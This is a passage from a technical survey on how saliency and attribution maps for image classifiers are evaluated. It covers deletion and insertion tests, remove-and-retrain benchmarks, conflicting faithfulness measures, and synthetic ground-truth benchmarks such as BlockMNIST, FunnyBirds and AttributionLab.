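| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.356 and 0.340 | 0.225 |
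| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.932 and 0.925 | 0.902 |

Removing the highlighted pixels first lowered the probability more slowly than removing pixels at random. Mandal and colleagues explain that the leaf fills most of the frame and the signs of disease are spread across it, so removing one compact region leaves plenty of diseased tissue. They conclude that insertion is the more informative test for these images.

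This is a reasonable explanation of why the network still recognized the disease without the highlighted region. Random removal thins the texture everywhere, which destroys evidence spread over the leaf more effectively. But the two random scores suggest that the replacement also had a large effect.

Removing a random 30% of a photograph's pixels produces the same kind of image as restoring a random 70%. Random deletion and random insertion should therefore have almost the same area under the curve if both tests use the same replacement for missing pixels. In the breast MRI study, with attention masking, the areas are 0.512 for deletion and 0.505 for insertion. In the leaf study they are 0.225 and 0.902, so the two tests almost certainly used different replacements, although the paper mentions only a blurred baseline. Petsiuk and colleagues set deleted pixels to zero and used blur only for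 insertion, and the leaf study may have done the same. If so, the choice of replacement changed the random score by 0.68, far more than any difference between a map and a random order.

Scattered pixels of the wrong colour also resemble noise, which this network handles badly. When Mandal and colleagues added noise to their test images, accuracy fell from 99.57% to 67.33% at the third of five severity levels. With blur, it stayed above 90% through the fourth. A compact hole creates fewer artificial edges than the same number of scattered pixels, so the random order may have won partly because it damaged the images more. Removing random blocks would have been a fairer comparison.

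The preference for insertion is also less convincing because it came after the results, and the maps' advantage on that test is only 0.02 to 0.03. Other researchers prefer deletion. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) argues that deletion starts from the real photograph and stays near it at first, while insertion starts from an arbitrary image far from any photograph. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) adds that the first few steps largely determine both scores, so insertion mostly describes how the network behaves near the blank image. This is a good argument against insertion, but only if the first deletions leave the image close to the original, and a few black patches were enough to take the MRI scans far from the training data.

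The two tests also favour different maps. *Making Sense of Dependence* varied the resolution of a single method on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and found that sharper maps did better on deletion and coarser ones on insertion. A spread-out map restores some secondary evidence early, which helps when the starting image contains nothing. This fits the leaf study, where Grad-CAM's broad maps did relatively well on insertion.

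Such differences can reverse a comparison between methods. In *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021), LRP with the epsilon rule scored 0.014 on deletion for ImageNet, much better than the 0.086 of XRAI, which ranks whole regions. XRAI scored better on insertion, with 0.40 against 0.28. Even a method that removes parts of the image can fail. In *Look at the Variance!*, covering patches one at a time gave worse insertion scores than a random order in three of four comparisons on ImageNet, as did gradient times input. Covering a patch measures its effect when the rest of the image is present, which is a poor guide to its effect when almost everything else is missing.

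### Removing pixels and retraining

If the problem is that the network has never seen damaged images, one can train it on some. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) propose this in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, under the name remove-and-retrain, or ROAR. The procedure has five steps:

1. Train a network and compute a map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-ranked share of pixels, say 30%, with a constant.
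3. Train a new network on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
5. Repeat for other shares and other methods, and for a random ranking.

The new network was trained on images with the constant patches, so a fall in accuracy should mean that the removal took away information about the class. Hooker and colleagues checked this on artificial data in which they knew which features were informative. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until 75% of the features were gone, when the informative ones began to be removed.

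The test takes a lot of computation, since Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for every combination of method and share of pixels removed. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) used three networks for each of eight methods at five shares, a total of 120 training runs. It therefore ran the test on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and left out ImageNet.

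Several popular methods performed about as well as a random ranking in the original benchmark. Later tests on CIFAR-10 gave similar results. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), removing the pixels chosen by integrated gradients, guided backpropagation or DeepSHAP did not lower accuracy until 70% of the pixels were gone. Grad-CAM did much better. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* also found that Grad-CAM outperformed integrated gradients, and concluded that satisfying axioms such as completeness doesn't guarantee a good ranking.

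However, a correct map can fail this test, because images contain a lot of redundant information and a new network can learn to use whatever remains. Hooker and colleagues point out that accuracy may not fall until every copy of the information is gone.

*GANMEX* (2020) raises a related objection. Deletion tests the network that the map explains, but ROAR tests a series of other networks, so its scores depend more on which pixels are informative in the dataset than on which ones the original network used. The X-ray network from the first section relied on a hospital's marker. Once the marker is removed from every image, a new network may learn to use the lungs and perform just as well. ROAR would then give a faithful map a poor score, and a map that highlighted the lungs might score no worse.

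### The shape of the hole

Retraining also lets the network learn from the pattern of removal. Suppose a map marks exactly the pixels of a goldfish, and the test replaces them with grey. This leaves a goldfish-shaped grey hole, and a network trained on such images can learn to recognize the shape. Its accuracy then stays high, so the map gets a bad score because it marked the goldfish precisely.

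Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) measured this leak in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. They trained a ResNet-18 on the masks alone, which record which pixels the test removes and contain no pixel values. The masks contained almost as much information about the class as the altered images did. The leak occurs only if the network can infer the mask from the altered image, which is easy when the removed pixels are all filled with a constant value.

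Their remedy, noisy linear imputation, fills each gap with a weighted average of neighbouring pixels plus a little noise, which makes the edge of the gap hard to find. The resulting test, ROAD ("remove and debias"), doesn't remove every influence of the mask's shape, because a large filled area is still recognizably smooth, and imputation can restore scattered pixels almost perfectly from their neighbours.

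Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, show how strong the effect of shape can be. They removed pixels from photographs of 200 bird species without using any map at all, and retrained the network each time. The table gives its accuracy:

| Share removed | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered random pixels | 75.6% | 71.0% | 62.0% |
| One random rectangle | 65.9% | 28.2% | 5.3% |

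Neither procedure uses any information about the network, but the rectangle looks like a far better explanation. The leaf study found the opposite without retraining, as removing scattered pixels did more harm than removing the compact regions that Grad-CAM highlighted. The datasets differ, so the comparison is only suggestive, but the results fit the idea that removing scattered pixels mainly harms a network that hasn't learned to ignore the gaps.

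Song and colleagues then blurred real maps before using them. The blurring program sees only the map, so it can't add information about the network. They express this with the data processing inequality:

$$I(Z;\tilde A \mid X)\le I(Z;A \mid X)$$

where $X$ is the image, $Z$ stands for the network and the attribution method, $A$ is the original map, $\tilde A$ is the blurred map, and $I$ measures how much the map reveals about $Z$ once the image is known. Yet Gaussian blur improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78. A filter that replaces each value with the largest in its neighbourhood did so in 74 and 76.

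They also construct an extreme case in which each image has two pixels and the label equals the first pixel. Half of the maps rank the first pixel higher and half rank the second higher, depending on the network and the method. Removing the higher-ranked pixel therefore leaves the label in half of the images. If every map is replaced with one that always ranks the first pixel higher, the test removes the label from every image. This is the best possible ROAR result, although the map no longer depends on the network.

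This proves that a map can get a better ROAR score without being more informative, but not that blurring makes maps worse. The average of ten noisy measurements contains less information than the ten readings, but it is usually closer to the truth than any one of them. Gradients fluctuate from pixel to pixel, so a blurred gradient may well rank regions more accurately than the original. The random rectangle is stronger evidence against the benchmark, because nobody could argue that it is a better estimate of anything.

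Across methods, the smoothness of the maps predicted the retrained accuracy, with an $R^2$ between 0.82 and 0.95. Song and colleagues therefore recommend reporting smoothness along with the score. Smoothness may also help explain Grad-CAM's good results on CIFAR-10. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* suggested this and smoothed the maps of its own method, which then performed about as well as Grad-CAM.

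### Why measures of faithfulness disagree

Some disagreements between tests come from artefacts such as black patches, but others would remain even if every test worked perfectly. Shanklin and colleagues compare three measures with different criteria for a good map. Here $s(x)$ is the score of the predicted class, $\phi$ is the map, and $R$ is the set of features that the map ranks highest.

Infidelity tests how well the map predicts changes in the score. One draws a random change $I$ to the input and compares the predicted change in the score with the actual one:

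$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi)=\mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(\phi^\top I-[s(x)-s(x-I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness, which come from work on text, look only at the selected features. If $x^R$ is the input with only the features in $R$ left and $x^{\setminus R}$ is the input without them, then

$$\mathrm{SUFF}(R)=s(x)-s(x^R),\qquad \mathrm{COMP}(R)=s(x)-s(x^{\setminus R})$$

Infidelity should be low, because the map should accurately predict changes in the score. Sufficiency should also be low, because the selected features should preserve the score on their own. Comprehensiveness should be high, because the score should drop sharply without those features. If the tests replace removed pixels in the same way, comprehensiveness can be calculated from a single point on the deletion curve and sufficiency from a single point on the insertion curve.

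Deletion and infidelity disagree on the three-pixel network. If the random change sets one of the three pixels to zero, each with equal probability, the score falls by 5, 1 or -3. The gradient (3, 1, -4) predicts falls of 6, 1 and -4, which gives an infidelity of (1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0.67. Gradient times input, (6, 1, -4), ranks the pixels in the same order and ties with the gradient on deletion. But infidelity multiplies each attribution by the change in the pixel, so the predicted falls become 12, 1 and -4, and the infidelity is 16.7. The absolute gradient, which did badly on deletion, also scores 16.7. Infidelity in this form is designed for sensitivities, so it penalizes contributions for being in different units.

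Shanklin and colleagues construct an example in which all three measures disagree. The input has four features, the score is 20, and removing the features one at a time lowers it by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They compare three maps, selecting the top two features of each:

| Map | Top two features | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
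| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Bold figures mark the best value in each column. The first map exactly predicts the effect of removing any one feature, so its infidelity is zero. But features 1 and 2 alone give a score of only 1, because feature 1 has most of its effect in combination with features 3 and 4. Features 2 and 3 alone keep the score at 7, the best of the three pairs. Removing features 3 and 4 lowers the score to 1, the largest drop. The model is well behaved in that adding a feature never lowers its score.

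Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is an incomplete requirement. An explanation can be accurate only with respect to a definite claim, and a map doesn't specify one. One reader takes it as a forecast of how the score would change, another as a list of features the network needed, and a third as a list of features that would have been enough. The researchers argue that the explanation's purpose should determine which claim to test, and therefore which measure to use.

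This argument explains the table well and matches the distinction between sensitivity, contribution and necessity. A radiologist who wants to know whether the network needed the lesion should look at comprehensiveness, whatever the infidelity score. The argument helps less with choosing what to put in place of the removed pixels. Shanklin and colleagues allow that this choice may be part of the claim in some settings and a source of measurement error in others. For the breast scans it looks like a source of error, because there is little reason to ask how the network would respond to intensities that no scan contains.

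They also cite a 2020 study by Tomsett and others, which applied reliability tests from psychology to saliency measures and found that the measures do not capture the same notion of fidelity. Researchers who report only one measure may therefore have chosen, perhaps unintentionally, the one on which their method does best.

### Training a method to pass the test

Since a formula defines the deletion and insertion scores, researchers can also train a program to produce maps that score well. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* used both scores as terms in a training objective in 2023. Two methods from 2026 build new explainers around these scores.

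Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, train a second network to produce a map from the internal activations of a fixed classifier. For each training image, their method, Ra-NEM, picks a random number k, keeps the k pixels ranked highest in the map, and replaces the rest with zeros, blur or noise. It rewards the second network if the classifier still gives a high probability to its original class. Choosing the top k pixels has no useful gradient, so the method adds random noise to the ranking and uses a smooth approximation of the cut-off.

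Møller and colleagues tested Ra-NEM on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and four classifiers, scoring each map by its insertion area minus its deletion area. Ra-NEM had the highest average, 0.494, against 0.422 for RISE and 0.374 for integrated gradients. It came first on three classifiers but fifth on VGG-16, where RISE beat it by 0.139, so training directly on this kind of objective doesn't guarantee the best score on every network. They suggest that the second network has to predict the ranking for a new image from its training, while RISE tries out masks on the image itself. Ra-NEM is much faster, taking 0.004 seconds per map against almost 13 for RISE.

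The scores again depended on what replaced the removed pixels. On a ConvNeXt classifier, Ra-NEM scored 0.466 with zeros and 0.261 with blur. It did better than RISE and integrated gradients with zeros, blur and noise, so changing the replacement doesn't always change which method ranks first.

A single ranking can be best for every k only if the best set of k pixels is always part of the best set of k + 1. Møller and colleagues call this condition monotonicity and concede that it is unrealistic for many models. Suppose pixel A alone scores 3, B and C each score 0 alone but 5 together, and adding either of them to A leaves the score at 3. The best single pixel is A, but the best pair is B and C, so no ranking is best for both k = 1 and k = 2.

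*Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) optimizes smooth versions of the deletion and insertion curves. Its method, AHA, can also train for a few extra steps on the image it is explaining. On a vision transformer, three such steps lowered the deletion area from 0.138 to about 0.12 and raised the insertion area from 0.61 to 0.65, better than all eight other methods in the comparison. Grad-CAM scored 0.286 for deletion and 0.498 for insertion.

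Schinagl and colleagues warn that optimizing single pixels could produce patterns of damage that exploit weaknesses of the classifier's architecture, which the deletion score would reward. They therefore remove squares from a grid of varying size and penalize isolated peaks in the map. These precautions make the map more likely to show evidence, but they also favor compact regions. If a classifier relied on scattered texture, AHA would be less likely to find it.

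It is also unclear how much of a learned map comes from the classifier. AHA's explainer contains DINOv3, a large vision model that already represents objects well, so the sharp outlines in its maps may partly come from DINOv3's representation of the photograph. Ra-NEM passes a weight-randomization test, which Møller and colleagues take as a sign that it doesn't simply segment the object. But Ra-NEM's second network takes the classifier's activations as input, so randomizing the classifier's weights would change the map even if that network only segmented objects.

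A high score for one of these maps still means that, with the replacements used in the test, hiding the pixels in this order lowers the classifier's probability quickly, or restoring them raises it quickly. That may be enough for someone who wants to know which part of an image to cover. But it is weaker evidence of faithfulness in any broader sense than the same score from a method that had not trained on the test, because the explainer may have learned the test's artefacts along with the classifier's evidence. Schinagl and colleagues themselves call the two curves proxy measures and also report results on ROAD and on an image-segmentation benchmark. ROAD is the more relevant of the two, but it also ranks and removes pixels, and experiments by Song and colleagues suggest that it too favours smooth maps.

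## Comparing maps with a known answer

One can also test a map by comparing it with an answer known in advance, instead of removing pixels. Researchers first judged backtracking against boxes that people had drawn around objects in photographs, the oldest answers of this kind. Later tests use artificial images, and sometimes artificial networks, whose designers decide which pixels matter.

### Boxes around objects

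Weakly supervised localization means finding objects with a network trained only on image labels, without bounding boxes. *CNN Fixations* tested this on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. Each method computed a map for the network's top guess and turned it into a box. The result counted as correct only if the guess was right and the box had an intersection over union (IoU) of at least 0.5 with a true box. IoU is the area inside both boxes divided by the area inside at least one of them. A box of the right size that is shifted sideways by a third of its width has an IoU of exactly 0.5, because it shares two thirds of its area with the true box and together they cover four thirds of that area.

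The table gives the percentage of images that each method got wrong:

| Method | VGG-16 | GoogLeNet | ResNet-101 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backtracking (CNN Fixations) | 55.22 | 57.53 | 54.31 | 56.72 |
| CAM | 57.20 (retrained network) | 60.09 | 48.34 | 55.37 |
| Grad-CAM | 56.51 | 74.26 | 64.84 | 75.29 |
| Gradient | 61.12 | 61.31 | 57.97 | 67.49 |
| Excitation backprop, contrastive | 64.18 | 69.25 | 65.94 | 64.97 |

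Backtracking did best on VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, and CAM did best on the other two. On the older AlexNet, the plain gradient did slightly better than backtracking (65.17 against 65.70, where lower is better).

These errors include every image the network misclassified, regardless of its map. If VGG-16 misclassified about 31% of the images, as Zhou and colleagues' VGG network did, backtracking found a good box for about 65% of the correctly classified images, and Grad-CAM for about 63%.

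Mopuri and colleagues also turned the maps into boxes differently depending on the method. They took the thresholds for CAM and Grad-CAM from the original papers, tuned the one for excitation backprop on a held-out set, and used their own outlier rule for backtracking. On GoogLeNet, ResNet-101 and DenseNet-121, CAM and Grad-CAM should give the same map at the last convolutional layer, apart from Grad-CAM's final ReLU, yet the two methods' errors differ by 14 to 20 percentage points. That gap probably comes from the thresholds, the choice of layer or some other implementation detail. Backtracking's lead of 1.3 points over Grad-CAM on VGG-16 is therefore weak evidence that tracing units finds objects better.

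Backtracking had a clearer lead in a pixel-by-pixel test. On photographs of bikes, cars and people, its average precision was 64.9%, against 60.1% for Grad-CAM and 36.9% for the gradient. This test penalizes coarse maps like Grad-CAM's. Another test used a GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet to find objects in PASCAL VOC, which has a different set of classes. A box counted regardless of the label the network gave. Backtracking and the plain gradient tied, each with a recall of 0.32 and a precision of 0.36.

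### Scores that do not fit together

Gandikota and Mishra tested their version of backtracking on MSRA-B, a set of photographs used for detecting the most conspicuous object. They report an accuracy of 0.98, a precision of 0.5, a recall of 0.8, an F-score of 0.7 and an IoU of 0.6. Precision is the share of highlighted pixels that lie on the object, and recall is the share of the object's pixels that the map highlights. They attribute the low precision to the maps also highlighting some background.

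The five figures can't all be right under the usual definitions. If $TP$ is the number of highlighted pixels on the object, $FP$ the number of highlighted pixels off it, and $FN$ the number of object pixels that the map misses, then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP},\qquad \text{IoU}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP+FN}$$

The IoU has the larger denominator, so it can't exceed the precision for any image, and the mean IoU can't exceed the mean precision. Rounding doesn't explain an IoU of 0.6 with a precision of 0.5. If we pool the pixels of all images, a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 0.8 imply an IoU of about 0.44.

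The F-score is less of a problem. It is normally the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which would be 0.62 here, but it could be 0.67 if both values were rounded down from the top of their rounding ranges.

The accuracy figure is harder to believe. If it is the share of all pixels that the map labels correctly, then the precision and recall imply that the average object covers only about 2% of the image. In a 224-by-224 photograph, that is a patch of about 32 by 32 pixels, which is very small for the most conspicuous object. The paper doesn't define its measures, so some may not have their usual meanings. It also gives no scores for other methods, so even consistent figures would not show whether backtracking did well.

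### The pointing game

Zhang and colleagues tested excitation backprop with the pointing game, which needs neither a threshold nor a rule for drawing boxes. For each class in a photograph, one finds the single highest point in that class's map. It is a hit if it falls on an object of the class and a miss otherwise. The score is

$$\frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits}+\text{misses}}$$

usually averaged over the classes. In a photograph of a zebra and an elephant, the map for "elephant" has to peak on the elephant, so the game also tests class sensitivity when several kinds of object are present.

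The game counts only the brightest pixel, so a map that peaks on the elephant still gets a hit when most of its attribution is on the zebra. A method that always points to the centre of the image would also score many hits on photographs with one large object in the middle. A variant avoids this by arranging several photographs in a grid and checking whether the map highlights the one that shows the class. However, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, note that such grids can be unlike anything in the training data, which is also the problem with blacked-out pixels.

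### Where the object is and what the network used

Tests that use boxes, outlines or the pointing game all compare the map with the object's location. The location is the right reference if the goal is to find objects, but it can mislead as a test of faithfulness. Draelos and Carin pointed out that the network may have used the background.

If a network recognizes boats by the water around them, a faithful map misses in the pointing game and its box overlaps too little with the boat, while a map that highlights the boat passes both tests. A faithful map can also fail when the network uses only part of an object. If the network recognizes dogs by their heads, and the head fills a quarter of the box around the dog, a perfectly faithful map has an IoU of only 0.25 and fails. When radiologists' outlines of lesions are the reference, a faithful map can fail for the same reasons.

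A method can also score well on these tests without describing the network. For example, a program that segments objects and ignores the classifier would do very well on all of them. This is a particular concern for backtracking, because its maps fell on sensible locations even in a network with random weights.

### A digit and a decoy

One way to know the answer in advance is to make images where only one region contains information about the label. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) did this with BlockMNIST in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* Each image consists of two blocks of 28 by 28 pixels, one above the other. The signal block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which is the label. The null block contains a square with lines drawn across it, whatever the label. The signal block is placed at random on the top or bottom of each image.

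A ResNet-18 and a small fully connected network both classified 99.99% of the test images correctly. Setting the null block to zero changed almost none of their predictions, so the networks relied on the digit. But the largest gradients appeared in both the digit block and the null block.

Shah and colleagues suspected that the gradient highlights the places where evidence appears in other images. They call this feature leakage. To test this, they made a second dataset in which the digit is always at the top. The gradients of networks trained on these images highlighted the digit and not the square, as the hypothesis predicts.

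A simplified version shows how leakage can arise. Each image has ten pixels. One of the first five is 1 or -1, which is the label, and all the others are 0. A network that adds up the first five pixels classifies every image correctly, and its gradient is 1 at all five, wherever the label is. A nonlinear network can have a different gradient for each image, so its gradient could be large only at the label's pixel. But Shah and colleagues prove that for an extremely wide network with one hidden layer, one of the solutions that training could converge to has equally large gradients at all five pixels and zero gradients at the other five. In their experiments, networks with 10,000 hidden units behaved the same way.

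Shah and colleagues conclude that the gradient fails to highlight the relevant features. This is true if "relevant" means that a pixel contributed to this decision. But the gradient seems right as a measure of sensitivity. The network has to check both places for a digit, so changing the null block could affect the score even though its current content doesn't. In the ten-pixel example, gradient times input gives the correct contributions because it is zero everywhere except at the label. It would not solve the problem in BlockMNIST, where the null block isn't black.

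How a network is trained also affects its gradient maps. Adversarial training, which uses images with small changes chosen to cause errors, makes a network less sensitive to such changes. After this training, the gradients highlighted only the digit. The same explanation method can therefore work well for one network and poorly for another, even if both are almost perfectly accurate on the same task.

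Some evidence suggests that leakage also affects photographs. Shah and colleagues retrained networks on images that kept only the pixels with the largest gradients, or only those with the smallest. When they kept less than 40% of the pixels in images from CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the networks learned more from the small-gradient pixels. This test has the same weaknesses as other retraining tests, including that a mask's shape can reveal information.

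### Birds with removable parts

FunnyBirds also uses artificial images, but it measures what the trained network relies on. Hesse and colleagues created 50 species of cartoon bird, with 50,000 training images and 500 test images. Each species has a unique combination of five parts, chosen from 4 beaks, 3 kinds of eyes, 4 kinds of feet, 6 kinds of wings and 9 tails, which allow 2,592 combinations.

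Because a computer draws the birds, it can redraw the same scene without the beak, leaving no black hole in the picture. The training images also include birds with missing parts, so the network has seen such images before. If the remaining parts fit several species, the training treats all of them as correct, with equal probability. This avoids most of the off-distribution problem of ordinary deletion tests.

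To compare a map with the network, Hesse and colleagues add up the attributions within each part. They then remove the parts one at a time and record how far the class score falls. Their measure of correctness is

$$\mathrm{SD}=\frac{1}{2}+\frac{\rho}{2}$$

averaged over the images, where $\rho$ is the Spearman rank correlation between the attributions and the falls. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random ranking scores 0.5 on average.

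The three-pixel network can stand in for a bird with three parts. Setting its pixels to zero one at a time lowers the network's score by 5, 1 and -3. Gradient times input, (6, 1, -4), ranks the pixels in the same order, so this map gets a score of 1. The absolute gradient, (3, 1, 4), ranks x3 first, so its rank correlation is -0.5 and the map's score is 0.25.

Another measure tests class sensitivity. For a given bird, Hesse and colleagues choose two other species that each share two of its parts, such as the beak and wings for one and the feet and tail for the other. The map for the first species should give more attribution to the beak and wings than the map for the second does, and the reverse should hold for the feet and tail. Random maps pass about half the time. A method that ignores the class always fails because its two maps are identical.

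The remaining tests measure completeness, for example by checking whether the parts a map marks as important are enough for the network to keep its prediction, and whether removing them changes the prediction. A penalty for marking irrelevant parts prevents a map from scoring well by highlighting the whole bird.

Hesse and colleagues compared 24 combinations of networks and methods. Among the methods that work on all three main networks (VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer), integrated gradients had the best average score. Taking absolute values slightly improved its completeness but reduced its class sensitivity, which made its overall score slightly worse. Grad-CAM and RISE tended to miss relevant parts. Hesse and colleagues suggest this is because the maps are coarse and the parts are small.

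Correctness was a weak point for every method. The maps were fairly good at finding the important parts but could not reliably rank them. This may be partly a limitation of the reference, because removing one part at a time measures its full importance only if the parts act separately. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that the parts generally don't act separately in the real network. If a bird's beak and tail each identify its species, removing either one may barely change the score, and a map that correctly gives both a large share would correlate poorly with the reference.

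### Setting the weights by hand

In BlockMNIST and FunnyBirds, training still determines how the network makes its decisions. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on images with informative objects in the centre and at the edges. It reached 100% accuracy but used only the objects at the edges. A map that correctly highlighted only the edge objects would fail a test that counted both groups of objects as the answer.

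They therefore set the network's weights by hand. Its task is to name the most common colour among several coloured patches on a plain background. For each colour (R, G, B), a detector computes

$$C(r,g,b)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(I_R(r)+I_G(g)+I_B(b)-2\big)$$

where $I_R(r)$ is 1 if the pixel's red value equals R and 0 for any other whole number, and the other two terms do the same for green and blue. An orange pixel with the values (255, 127, 0) gives 1 + 1 + 1 - 2 = 1 in the orange detector. If its green value were 128, the result would be 0. Later layers count the pixels of each colour, and the counts become the class scores. The network has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, about half as many parameters as a small ResNet.

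This design determines the correct map, in which every pixel in the patches matters equally and the background doesn't matter. Orange pixels support "orange", while pixels of the other patch colours count against it once the softmax compares the scores.

To score a map, Zhang and colleagues use versions of precision and recall that take the size of the attributions into account. If $a_j$ is the attribution of pixel $j$, scaled to lie between -1 and 1, and $g_j$ is 1 for relevant pixels and 0 for the rest, then

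$$\text{precision}=\frac{\sum_j|a_jg_j|}{\sum_j|a_j|},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{\sum_j|a_jg_j|}{\sum_j|g_j|}$$

A method passes if its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is at least 0.5. This is a lenient standard. For example, a map that assigns 1 to each of 100 relevant pixels and 0.2 to each of 900 background pixels has a precision of 0.36, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of 0.53, so it passes.

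| Method | Result at an F1 score of 0.5 |
|---|---|
| DeepSHAP | passes without signs; fails for positive and for negative attributions separately |
| Integrated gradients | passes with the true background as baseline; fails with black |
| Occlusion (covering patches) | passes with the true background as the covering colour; fails with black |
| LIME | passes with two ways of dividing the image into regions; fails with a third |
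| Grad-CAM | passes for positive attributions only |

LIME hides regions of the image in many combinations and fits a linear model to the network's outputs, so its map can't show detail finer than those regions.

The result for integrated gradients shows how sensitive the method is to its baseline. The true background colour is (20, 20, 20), which looks almost black. Background pixels automatically get zero attribution when that colour is the baseline, but they can get some when the baseline is pure black, and that was enough for the method to fail the test.

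A method that fails this test is not faithful for every network of this kind, though it may be for some, and a method that passes may still fail on other networks. The hand-set network is also unusual because its detectors respond only to values within one unit of their target, on a scale from 0 to 255. Trained filters are unlikely to be so narrow, so gradient methods may do worse on this network than on an ordinary one. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't fully resemble a trained network.

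Knowing the answer also makes it possible to test the removal tests. Zhang and colleagues added channels to the network that respond unpredictably to any colour outside the design, to imitate a trained network's behaviour on unfamiliar images. They then ranked the attribution methods by each removal test and by their true F1 scores. The table gives the rank correlation between the two rankings:

| Network's response to unfamiliar colours | Insertion | Deletion | Sensitivity-N |
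|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| None | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.81 |

Sensitivity-N compares the summed attributions of sets of pixels with the change in output when those pixels are removed. All three tests became less accurate when the network responded erratically, and insertion became useless. This supports the concern that damaged images distort removal tests. But even without erratic responses, insertion agreed only moderately with the true ranking, so other factors must matter too.

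In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) pair hand-built networks with artificial data. Each pairing checks one simple behaviour, like a software engineer's unit test. In one test, the value zero carries information, as a heart rate of zero would for a patient. Any method that multiplies by the input gives this feature no attribution, just as it gives none to black pixels. In another, some features add the same amount to every class score and so have no effect on the probabilities. Lee and colleagues count attributions to these features as errors, which is right when explaining the probability but not when explaining the class score. They also found a discrepancy in how a popular software library implements one of the methods, which is useful to know because a programming error can look like a weakness of the method.

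### Pixels that cancel noise

A network can rely on a pixel that contains no information about the class. Suppose that one patch of a scan shows a possible lesion but also varies with the lighting, while another patch shows only the lighting. Write $s$ for the lesion signal and $d$ for the lighting. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, describe this with two variables:

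$$x_1=s+d,\qquad x_2=d$$

If the lighting is independent of the lesion, $x_2$ alone contains no information about the lesion. But a network can recover the signal exactly by computing $x_1-x_2=s$. Its weights are 1 and -1, so the gradient gives both variables equal importance. Statisticians call $x_2$ a suppressor variable because it removes noise from another variable.

If $s=1$ and $d=3$, the inputs are 4 and 3. Gradient times input gives 4 and -3, which add up to the output of 1. Setting $x_2$ to zero would raise the output to 4, so the network depends on this pixel and the map is faithful in marking it.

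Suppressors can get the largest attribution. In another example from Gjølbye and colleagues, the class depends on whether two signals, $s_1$ and $s_2$, have the same sign. The inputs are $x_1=s_1+d$, $x_2=s_2-d$ and $x_3=d$, where $d$ is noise. The best score function is $(x_1-x_3)(x_2+x_3)$, and its gradient is $(s_2,\ s_1,\ s_1-s_2)$. If $s_1=1$ and $s_2=-1$, the gradient is $(-1,\ 1,\ 2)$, and the largest value belongs to the pixel that contains only noise.

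*XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) presents a benchmark built around this problem, with one linear and three nonlinear tasks. The images combine noise with Tetris shapes, which determine the class. In some versions, smoothing the noise makes neighbouring pixels vary together, so background pixels near a shape can act as suppressors. Popular methods often did no better than random maps or edge detectors.

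Gjølbye and colleagues propose PatternLocal, a method for removing such attributions. It approximates the network near the image with a linear model, then replaces each pixel's weight in that model with a measure of how closely the pixel varies with the model's output across similar training images. In the two-variable example, $x_2$ gets zero because it is independent of the output $s$. PatternLocal clearly beat the other methods on most of the nonlinear tasks tested. But simple edge filters did as well or better when the shapes moved and rotated against smoothed noise. Edge filters have an advantage on these images because the shapes have sharp outlines, but they failed on example brain scans with artificial lesions.

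These results need careful interpretation because Gjølbye and colleagues tuned the methods' settings on a separate set of images with known answers. This gave every method a fair chance, but ordinary photographs have no known answers to tune against.

Whether marking a suppressor is an error depends on what the map is for. Gjølbye and colleagues give the example of a network that predicts epilepsy from activity in one brain region and uses a recording from a healthy region to cancel noise. A map that marked both regions would mislead a doctor looking for the source of the seizures, but an engineer would want to see both, since the network would fail if the second recording were faulty. Clark and colleagues count the second region as a false positive because they want explanations to identify features related to the class. That is a reasonable goal, but it differs from faithfulness to the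 network, so some of the maps that scored low on smoothed noise may be faithful. Unsmoothed noise has no suppressors, so they can't explain low scores there.

### Planted shapes and a test of the tests

*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) placed small shapes on crowded pictures from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The six classes are filled and empty circles, squares and triangles. The backgrounds come from the same collection for every class, so they can't help the network identify the class, and the test images use new ones. Two convolutional networks, a ConvNeXt, and a vision transformer each reached about 99% accuracy.

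The reference is a mask of the shape. Domeniconi and colleagues score a map $L$ by its cosine similarity to the mask $G$:

$$\frac{L\cdot G}{\lVert L\rVert\,\lVert G\rVert}$$

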